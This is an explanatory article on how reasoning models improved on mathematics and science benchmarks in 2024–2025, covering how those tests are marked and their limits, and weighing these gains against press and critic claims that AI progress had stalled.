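# Reasoning models' gains in mathematics and science and the claims that AI had stalled, 2024–2025

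## What is a reasoning model, and what do the tests in this dispute measure?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long line of working before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely available one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and by the end of 2025 Google, DeepSeek and others offered similar models. Reasoning models did far better than earlier chat models on competition mathematics, research-level problems and graduate science questions. Over the same months, reporters, critics and many users said that AI progress had stalled. The test gains and the claims of a stall conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tests measure something narrower than "progress".

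### From predicting text to working through a problem

All of these models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, which included a good deal of mathematics and computer code. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter article from the week after the o1-preview release, gives an example of what a model can learn this way. In ordinary documents, "4" nearly always follows "2+2=", so a model that has learned to predict documents will produce the "4", whether or not it has anything like a concept of number.

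A model fresh from pretraining does little more than continue text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an ordinary chat model by training it further on examples of good answers, and then usually on human judgements about which of two answers is better. When asked for the capital of Australia, the chat model immediately answers "Canberra" in a polite sentence.

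A reasoning model can be built on the same pretrained model as a chat model, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning model, R1, and its chat model, V3. The differences between the two came from later training, mainly training that rewarded attempts with a correct final answer. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and the user waits while it does so. Understanding AI illustrates the benefit with the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. The full sum probably appears nowhere in the training text, so a model has no ready continuation for it. But "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" surely do appear, and a model that writes the running totals 7, 11, 16, 4, 11, 6 reaches the answer through small sums that it can do.

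By 2024 most chat models also wrote out steps when a problem looked hard. The newer models kept going for much longer and, more importantly, went back to revise earlier steps. The same article describes a seating puzzle with fifteen guests, five tables of three and a list of people who refuse to sit together. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model that year, filled three tables, leaving two for Henry, Louise and Margaret, no two of whom could sit together. It could not solve the puzzle without moving someone already seated, but it filled the last two tables anyway. o1 ran for 35 seconds, revised its plan along the way, and produced a seating that worked.

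Everything a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so writing down a doubt can change what it writes next. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an early version of the model squaring both sides of an equation, breaking off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and going back to the start. Without this kind of self-correction, long chains of reasoning would be unreliable. A model that goes wrong on 2 percent of its steps and never catches its mistakes would complete fifty steps correctly only about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50).

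Reasoning step by step takes computing power while the model answers. This is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computing used in training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, reported that o1 improved steadily as it spent longer on each question. A model can use more test-time compute by producing a longer chain of reasoning or by running many times on the same question. OpenAI gave o1's mathematics results in three versions: one sample per problem, the most common answer among 64 samples, and the answer that a separate scoring program picked from 1,000 samples.

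A model's reported score may be its single-attempt accuracy, which tables abbreviate to pass@1, or the accuracy of its majority vote over 64 attempts, cons@64. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 204, and 30 of 64 attempts reach it while no other answer appears more than ten times. The majority answer is then correct, although more than half of the attempts were wrong. A company can therefore honestly report two quite different scores for the same model on the same test, and comparing one company's majority-vote score with another's single-attempt score reveals little about the models.

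OpenAI hid its models' raw chains of thought and instead showed users a summary that the model generated. To most users, a reasoning model was mainly a chat model that took half a minute or more to reply.

### Tests that a machine can mark

The tests in this dispute can be ranked by who or what can tell that the work is right.

The easiest of these tests is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which US high-school students sit if they do well enough in an earlier round. According to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs it, the exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking only requires comparing each answer with the correct number. A blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, so luck plays almost no part. But each question is worth nearly seven percentage points, so small gaps between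 models on one year's exam mean very little.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped choose problems for competitions, says that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the hard part is doing the calculation correctly in the twelve minutes available. If this one person's judgement is right, the AIME rewards exactly what a long and careful chain of thought provides, and a model could improve on it enormously without getting much better at having ideas.

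GPQA Diamond is a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question has four options, so grading only requires checking the chosen letter. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a public library of test code, says that domain experts wrote the questions to go beyond what a basic internet search would turn up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, describes the Diamond subset as harder and of higher quality than the full collection. Blind guessing earns about a quarter of the marks, so that is the baseline for scores. OpenAI warned that a high score shows a model can solve some problems one would expect a PhD to solve, but does not show that it equals a PhD in everything else.

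FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI, also uses answers that a machine can check, but its mathematics is much harder. It has hundreds of original problems, nearly all of them unpublished, which lowers the risk that the answers appeared in a model's training text. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that the Tier 4 problems began as short research projects by professors and postdocs. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

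How a test is run affects how its results should be read. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may write and run Python code, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, often an integer and sometimes an algebraic expression. Epoch's standard run limits each attempt to a million tokens. Other runs have had no cap. The system in *AI co-mathematician* used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or calls to the model, so its result came from the same test as a standard Epoch result but under different limits.

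FrontierMath's answer key also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents the original set, which had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42 percent of the set had contained some error. Every FrontierMath score from 2024 and 2025 predates the correction and is therefore rough. The errors probably lowered scores more often than they raised them, because a model that found the right answer lost the point if the stored answer was wrong.

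A more basic limit of automatic checking is that it covers only the final answer. Suppose a problem is to count the arrangements of a certain kind on a grid of a hundred squares. A solver can count the cases for small grids by computer, spot a pattern and extend it to a hundred squares, getting the right answer without knowing why the pattern holds. Epoch tried to write problems that resist guessing. Even so, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that it is not obvious how far tests of this kind measure mathematical reasoning, since a right answer can also come from memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut.

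### Proofs, and problems without an answer key

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires contestants to write a proof for each of six problems, in two sessions of four and a half hours over two days. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a statement in which an OpenAI researcher estimated that a top human solver needs about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and about 100 for an IMO problem. Although the statement announced the company's own success, its figures are close to the time the exams allow, which is 12 minutes per problem for the AIME and 90 for the IMO.

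The six Olympiad problems vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that the first problem of each day might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while the last can be very hard even for a professional. The ladder therefore ranks tests by how their answers are checked, not strictly by difficulty. A Tier 4 problem with a numerical answer may well be harder than the first problem of an Olympiad, which needs a proof.

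No program can mark these proofs by comparing them with a key, since one problem may have many valid solutions and a long argument can fail at a single line. At the Olympiad, people mark the proofs, a process that vEnhance (2025), who has worked as a coordinator (the IMO's word for a marker), describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Before the exam, the organisers fix a marking scheme for each problem, which sets out what partial progress is worth. Each national team's leader and coordinators from the host country then read the team's solutions and agree on the mark for each. Marking six problems this way takes a lot of skilled labour, which is the main reason tests with final answers are so much more common.

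The alternative to a qualified reader is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows, so that the proof establishes the formal statement at its head. A small core program, the kernel, does this checking and, according to the Lean reference manual, nothing else. Lean does not check that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind, so somebody still has to read the statement, though perhaps not the hundreds of lines below it. For deciding how much further checking a proof needs, the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as proofs by someone who is trying to mislead.

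AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that held the AI record at the Olympiad before July 2025, wrote its proofs only in Lean, a formal language that software can check. Reasoning models mostly write their proofs in ordinary prose, so a person has to check them.

The top level consists of open problems, which are mathematical questions that nobody is known to have answered. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, still had no accepted proof at the end of 2025. A computer can test even numbers one by one, but no number of successes would prove the conjecture, though a single counterexample would disprove it. Some other open problems could also be settled by a counterexample that is easy to check once found. In general, though, open problems have no answer key or marking scheme, and there is no assurance that a solution of reasonable length exists. Whoever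 judges a claimed solution has to check the argument and also search the literature, because an earlier solution may exist and be hard to find. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* contrasts the nine hours of the Olympiad with the nine years that a problem at the research frontier can take.

### The models and their dates

Much confusion in the argument comes from people who had different models in mind, sometimes under the same name.

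- **o1-preview** (OpenAI), September 2024. This was an early version of o1. The announcement also gave results for the stronger o1 itself, which the public could not yet use.
- **o1** (OpenAI), December 2024.
- **o3 as announced** (OpenAI), December 2024. OpenAI published results but did not release the model to the public.
- **DeepSeek-R1** (DeepSeek), January 2025. The company put the model online for anyone to download.
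- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** (Google), March 2025.
- **o3 as released** (OpenAI), April 2025.
- **GPT-5** (OpenAI), August 2025. In ChatGPT it came with a model router, software that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or to a reasoning model.

On the day OpenAI announced o3, the essay *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* argued that progress was continuing but had become "increasingly illegible", with large gains in mathematics, science and programming and only marginal ones on everyday tasks. That would explain why specialists noticed the gains and most users did not. Alternatively, the tests may have overstated the models' abilities, and the users' impression of little progress may have been correct.

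## Who said AI progress had stalled, and what did they mean?

Critics had predicted a stall for years before such claims became news. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind all of these models, was "hitting a wall." The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, credits him with the phrase. In November 2024, people inside the AI companies began making similar-sounding claims to reporters. Over the next nine months, essayists and then ordinary users took up the claim, and its meaning changed as it spread.

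### Orion

The Information, a technology news site, first published the story about Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next large model. TechCrunch picked it up on 9 November in *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024). According to passages reprinted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had tried it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better with language but possibly no better at programming.

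OpenAI's researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of good training text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that the company trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1, and that one employee worried the new model could come to resemble the old ones.

On 13 November, Bloomberg reported disappointing results from new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in an article that TechCentral republished. Two people familiar with Orion said that it fell short on programming questions unlike those in its training. OpenAI did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is a less demanding comparison than The Information's, because GPT-4 came out only a few months after the original ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. Anthropic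 had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost.

All of these sources spoke anonymously, and none gave a test score. OpenAI was still refining Orion, so the sources who discussed it were judging an unfinished product. But people close to three competing companies each described a new model that had fallen short of its makers' expectations, so it is hard to attribute the reports to one disgruntled employee.

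The best-known person associated with the claim was Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, argued early for ever larger training runs, and left in 2024 to start a rival called Safe Superintelligence. The Reuters story *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported him as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Lovely points out that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors, so it suited him to say that spending more no longer worked. His argument can still be judged on its merits, and he gave it in full at the NeurIPS research conference that December. He said that computing power keeps growing but the text to train on does not, because "we have but one internet" (quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). The Decoder reports that he proposed agents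 (systems that carry out tasks on their own), training text written by models, and more test-time compute as ways forward.

On both occasions Sutskever was talking about pretraining. Most of the Reuters story was about what might replace it. A dozen scientists, researchers and investors told Hu and Tong that the techniques behind o1 could reshape the competition between companies. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, had told a conference in October that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That comparison helps explain why OpenAI seemed so relaxed, but it may not carry over to tasks like writing a legal brief, because poker has fixed rules and a clear winner.

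Altman responded to the reports that week by posting "There is no wall", but offered no evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the scaling laws (the observed pattern that models improve as their size, data and computing power grow) were "empirical regularities". He said he would bet on their continuing, though he was not certain, and that a lack of data could derail progress. Both men had investors to reassure, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Neither denied that the particular models in the reports had disappointed.

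### GPT-4.5

Outsiders could check the story once OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two weeks earlier, Altman had written that it would be the company's "last non-chain-of-thought model" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Two former employees said OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks".

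OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) sets its scores beside those of GPT-4o and of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, here in its "high" setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
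| MMMLU (knowledge questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

The company reported these figures itself, but they do not make its new product look especially good. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, and its AIME score was nearly four times as high, so a larger pretraining run clearly still improved results. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored another 50 points higher on AIME, although it did worse than either chat model on the freelance jobs. Training a model to reason had greatly improved its mathematics without making it better at everything.

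OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. In three sets of comparisons, they preferred GPT-4.5 on 57 to 63 percent of queries, where 50 percent would mean no preference. A user who switched between the two might well have needed a few days to notice the difference.

Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called it proof that scaling could continue, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. They judged it by different standards. Compared with GPT-4o, it showed that more pretraining could still improve a model. But many early users, Kahn reports, compared it with o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that a very expensive model did worse than these at mathematics, programming and logic. The success of reasoning models probably made pretraining's slowdown look worse than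 it was, because by February 2025 GPT-4.5 was competing with them.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 to much higher expectations, many of which Altman had created. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Users were posting its mistakes within hours.

Some of the trouble had little to do with the model's abilities. OpenAI had removed the older models from most people's ChatGPT on the same day, and the model router was faulty for part of that day. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) quotes Altman as saying the fault made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Thousands of people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI restored it for subscribers on the cheapest paid plan within days, and BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To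 More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that it was back in the model menu for every paying user less than a week after the launch. Altman also promised a "warmer" GPT-5.

Marcus published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* on 9 August. He did not think GPT-5 was a terrible model, and it had answered several of his first questions correctly. But he complained that it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the month before, whereas GPT-4 had been a radical advance on GPT-3. GPT-5 still made illegal moves in chess and failed to match parts to wholes in pictures. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus says the essay drew more than 163,000 views and lists other outlets that had turned sceptical.

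Three days later the computer scientist Cal Newport made the argument in the New Yorker, in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He begins with the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI published in 2020. He writes that larger pretraining runs produced the big improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that Orion showed the method was no longer working as well. xAI had the same problem with Grok 3, which it pretrained on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips without clearly beating its competitors. The companies turned to post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Tuning can make a Camry more useful, he writes, but will never turn it into a Ferrari. He therefore expected steady, gradual improvement and no major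 disruption of the job market.

This argument depends on whether post-training is only tuning. The comparison with a car fits mathematics badly. GPT-4.5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on the AIME, at many times the price, while o3-mini, which Newport would count as a souped-up car, scored 78 points higher. The comparison fits the published scores for freelance programming much better. Newport was generalising from the kind of work that post-training had improved least, while his opponents often generalised from mathematics.

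### Four claims under one name

By the autumn of 2025 people were using "wall", "plateau" and "stalled" for at least four different claims. Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, an essay from December 2024, shows how easily these claims were mixed. It starts with Orion's modest gains, moves on to the failure of scaling laws in general, sets aside o1's progress in mathematics as "optimization", and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, remains far off. After the GPT-5 launch, Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* also drew a conclusion about AGI, this time from problems with a product launch. Problems such as a broken router and a missing menu are weak evidence about the future of AI.

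The narrowest claim is that larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains. Lovely separated it from the other claims within days of the first Orion story, and CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* likewise answered that pretraining is only one part of building a model. The evidence for the claim was good by the standards of a secretive industry: leaks about three companies, Sutskever's remarks, and later the public release of GPT-4.5. Oriol Vinyals, who leads work on Gemini at Google, said that each improvement from greater size now took exponentially more effort, according to The Decoder's account of Sutskever's talk.

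That should have surprised nobody, because the scaling laws had implied it from the beginning. Newport describes the law as a power law, which is right, and as a curve like a hockey stick, which gives the wrong picture. What falls along a power law is the model's error in predicting text, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts that error by about the same fraction. Suppose for illustration that the fraction is a tenth. Ten times the computing takes an error of 1.00 down to 0.90, a hundred times takes it to 0.81, and a thousand times to about 0.73. The third tenfold increase buys slightly less than the first and costs a hundred times as much. The disappointment of 2024 was that companies had reached the expensive part of the curve, where good new text was also running short, and had expected the products to feel more improved than they did. (The law predicts error on text. It does not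 say how much more useful a model becomes when that error falls.)

None of this conflicts with rising mathematics scores, because companies got most of those gains from training done after pretraining and from test-time compute. Pretraining was still improving results, as GPT-4.5's AIME result shows, but even if it had stopped, the scores might have kept climbing for a while.

Most people who complained about GPT-5 meant that the chatbot they used every day had stopped getting better. Their evidence was their own experience, which was mixed. Newport describes a popular YouTuber's tests, in which GPT-5 built a better chess game with Pokémon for pieces than an earlier reasoning model had, and wrote a better video script than GPT-4o. GPT-4o made a better birthday invitation and thumbnail image. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were a lot more useful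 to them than the 2024 ones. His remark is hearsay, though nobody had much better evidence at the time. Newport grants that newer models wrote more naturally and produced better code.

"Stopped" is therefore too strong, but "slowed" is plausible, and either would be consistent with rising mathematics scores. A birthday invitation has no correct answer that a longer chain of thought could find. A model could go from failing the AIME to a nearly perfect score without writing better invitations, and people who used it only for invitations would be right to report no change.

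Marcus's own, more fundamental objection is that language models do not really reason, in the sense that they fail when a problem differs enough from the examples in their training. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and Marcus traces his work on it to 1998. He cited as evidence GPT-5's errors in chess, an Apple paper on puzzles, and a new Arizona State University study that called chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training data.

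Marcus also described his position as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", which is compatible with better mathematics. Old contest problems are plentiful, so a model might become superb at them through practice and still lose track of the pieces on a chessboard. Good results on FrontierMath's unpublished problems are harder to attribute to practice, though a familiar technique may solve even a new problem. Marcus does not say how unfamiliar a problem must be before success on it would count as evidence against his view, so almost any result can be read as either reasoning or very thorough practice.

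François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, made a more definite claim in November 2024. According to The Decoder's article on Orion, he argued that language models cannot solve mathematics problems by themselves and need discrete search, a separate method that systematically tries different paths to a solution. Three months later, o3-mini's AIME score made that look wrong, at least for contest problems. Chollet's defenders could reply that a reasoning model is doing a kind of search when it tries one approach in its chain of thought, abandons it and tries another. If so, his claim fairly describes how reasoning models work and no longer counts against them.

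The remaining claim is a forecast that this method will not lead to human-level AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit" and that other training approaches might be needed. Marcus argued that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that pure scaling will reach AGI.

The argument depends on what "pure scaling" means. If it means making pretraining runs bigger and changing nothing else, the leading companies had stopped relying on it well before August 2025, as Newport's own history shows, so evidence that pretraining had slowed counts against a plan they had already dropped. If it means any combination of language models and more computing, a slowdown in pretraining settles much less, and a critic also needs an argument about reasoning models. Lovely had made one in November 2024.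 OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy rising in a straight line while computing rose by multiples, so each equal gain required several times more computing than the last, and the company had left the actual amounts of computing off the chart. He concluded that AGI might be possible by this route and still cost more than hiring people. That seems a better objection than anything based on the GPT-5 launch, because it applies to the method the companies were using.

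Rising mathematics scores cannot refute a forecast about AGI, since a machine could win every mathematics contest and still be unable to run an office. The forecasters were also closer to the companies' views than their tone suggests. Marcus told Newport that AGI might come as early as the 2030s, given new techniques. He disagreed with Altman at least as much about how to build AGI as about when it would arrive. Marcus favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

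### Did the public miss the gains?

There is little evidence that the public failed to notice the models' improvement during this period. Many accounts, including some by people impressed with the models, assume that only specialists noticed it.

Newspapers and magazines did tell their readers about reasoning models. The Reuters story that made Sutskever's remark famous explained how o1 worked and said that the approach suited mathematics and programming. Bloomberg mentioned o1 in a sentence near the end of its story. Some later coverage was less helpful. In his New Yorker article, Newport presents the o3 family mainly as a list of product names and mentions neither the AIME nor the Olympiad gold medal that OpenAI had claimed the month before. On his own site, he called the models "inscrutably named" and wrote of increases on specific benchmarks. A reader of both pieces would learn that some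 test scores had gone up, but not that the tests included hard mathematics or that the change was large.

Supporters of the campaign for GPT-4o had noticed a difference between two models and disliked it. Many of them seem to have missed GPT-4o's manner, which would explain why Altman promised more warmth rather than better mathematics. The campaign was also small, and petitions tend to attract people who are annoyed. Marcus counted 3,000 signatures and Newport more than 4,000. The larger count is about one signature for every 25,000 of the hundred million users ChatGPT had reached soon after its launch.

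Some of the disappointed users had valued earlier reasoning models and judged GPT-5 against them. One former fan of OpenAI told Marcus that o3 had been a very good model and GPT-5 an "utter disappointment". Others had never used a reasoning model, and GPT-5's router could send two people's questions to very different models. Access to a reasoning model did not always satisfy users either. A specialist who commented under Newport's post had only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at work. On another reader's advice, the specialist tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a puzzle from work and got confident nonsense with invented references.

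Marcus also cites the betting site Polymarket, where the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75 to 14 percent in an hour. Those bettors were comparing OpenAI with its rivals, and they could have placed the same bets even if they thought every company was improving quickly.

Neither Marcus nor Newport cites a survey that asked people whether they knew what reasoning models could do, so the belief that the public missed the gains rests on complaints and guesswork. An ordinary opinion poll would not fill the gap, because people who say that AI is improving fast may be thinking of fake videos, while those who say that it has stalled may know all about the mathematics and not care. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered* quotes Newport calling GPT-5 "a great piece of technology" but not the transformative one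 that people had been led to expect. Answers to a poll could easily mix up how good the technology is with whether it met expectations.

Forecasts are a poor substitute, because they record what people expect AI to do, not what they know it has done. They do give some reason for caution about the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

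The trend in test scores is easier to establish. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score on the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models may not account for the whole change, because April was five months before the release of o1-preview. The index also doesn't measure whether people get better help with everyday tasks such as writing emails. But when the New Yorker and others suggested that language models had stalled, the scores were rising faster than in the years of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

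## How much did scores rise, and what raised them?

In September 2024, GPT-4o typically solved one or two of the AIME's 15 questions. Less than a year later, GPT-5 solved about 14. OpenAI tested both models itself, and reported the first result in its announcement of o1 and the second in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The GPQA Diamond scores in the table below are also OpenAI's own, and outside organisations measured the rest. The FrontierMath scores are from Epoch AI's page on the original problem set and its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

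| Date | Model | Scores | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | AIME 2024: 9.3%; GPQA Diamond: 50.6% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | AIME 2024: 44.6%; GPQA Diamond: 73.3% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | AIME 2024: 74.4%; GPQA Diamond: 77.3% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 as announced | ARC-AGI-1: 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computing | ARC Prize |
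| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3: 10% | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | AIME 2025: 94.6% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | GPQA Diamond: 88.4% | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4: 13% | Epoch AI |

The September 2024 scores measure accuracy on a single attempt. GPT-5 Pro is a version of GPT-5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so its scores took more computing.

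The AIME rows compare exams from two different years, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's score as 12 percent in the text of its announcement but 9.3 percent in the table beneath. Neither difference matters much compared with a rise of 85 points. About 65 of those points were already public in September 2024, two months before the first reports about Orion.

Leading models solved under 2 percent of FrontierMath's problems when Epoch AI launched the test in November 2024, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10 percent, which is slightly too low because connection faults stopped 21 of its 290 attempts and Epoch counted those as wrong. Getting all 21 right would have raised its score to only 17 percent. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned,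 reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that uses far more computing per question, scored 29 percent on the same tiers.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and reported that o1 beat them, the first model to do so. But o1's overall score is an average of three subjects in which it had improved by very different amounts. These are the single-attempt scores:

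| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

In physics, o1 made less than a fifth as many mistakes as GPT-4o. In biology, it still got 31 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o.

The biology result calls for some caution because it rests on very few questions. OpenAI's table does not give the number, but the three models' majority-vote scores in biology (63.2, 73.7 and 68.4 percent) match 12, 14 and 13 right answers out of 19. On 19 questions, a gain of 7.6 points is about one and a half questions. Chemistry is better evidence that the improvement was uneven. It must make up nearly half of the test to produce the overall averages, and o1 still got more than a third of it wrong.

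OpenAI did not explain the difference. A physics question often turns into a calculation, which a long chain of thought can carry out and check. A biology question may depend on a single fact that the model either picked up in pretraining or did not, and no amount of working will supply it. That is a guess, though a plausible one. A lack of practice in biology might also explain it, since OpenAI has not published o1's training questions. (DeepSeek trained R1 on about twice as many biology questions as physics questions.)

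### What o3's extra points cost

ARC-AGI-1 is further from school subjects. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. In December 2024, o3 was tested on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept from the public, and it scored 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

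Dividing the published token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so almost all the extra computing went to more attempts rather than longer ones. At the prices ARC Prize applied in December 2025, a puzzle cost $26 in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the more expensive one, which scored 12 points higher. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

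The dollar figures are rough, because this version of o3 never went on sale and ARC Prize had to use another model's price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an early figure of $6,677 for 400 puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. In spring 2025, ARC Prize raised its estimate for the expensive setting from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The later repricing lowered the estimate again, though the amount of computing stayed the same throughout.

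François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, had argued a month earlier that language models needed a separate search method to solve mathematics problems. He now called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He thought it was probably searching through possible chains of thought, with another model scoring them, but said this was speculation. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which The Decoder reported scored only 53 percent at the medium setting.

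### How the training works

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1 and o3, but DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The simplest case is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model, without first training it on examples of good reasoning.

The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as an old competition problem, and writes 16 separate solutions. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
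2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to solutions that put the working and the answer in the required places. Nobody marks the working itself.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that solutions like the better ones become more likely and solutions like the worse ones become less likely.

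The number computed in the third step is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

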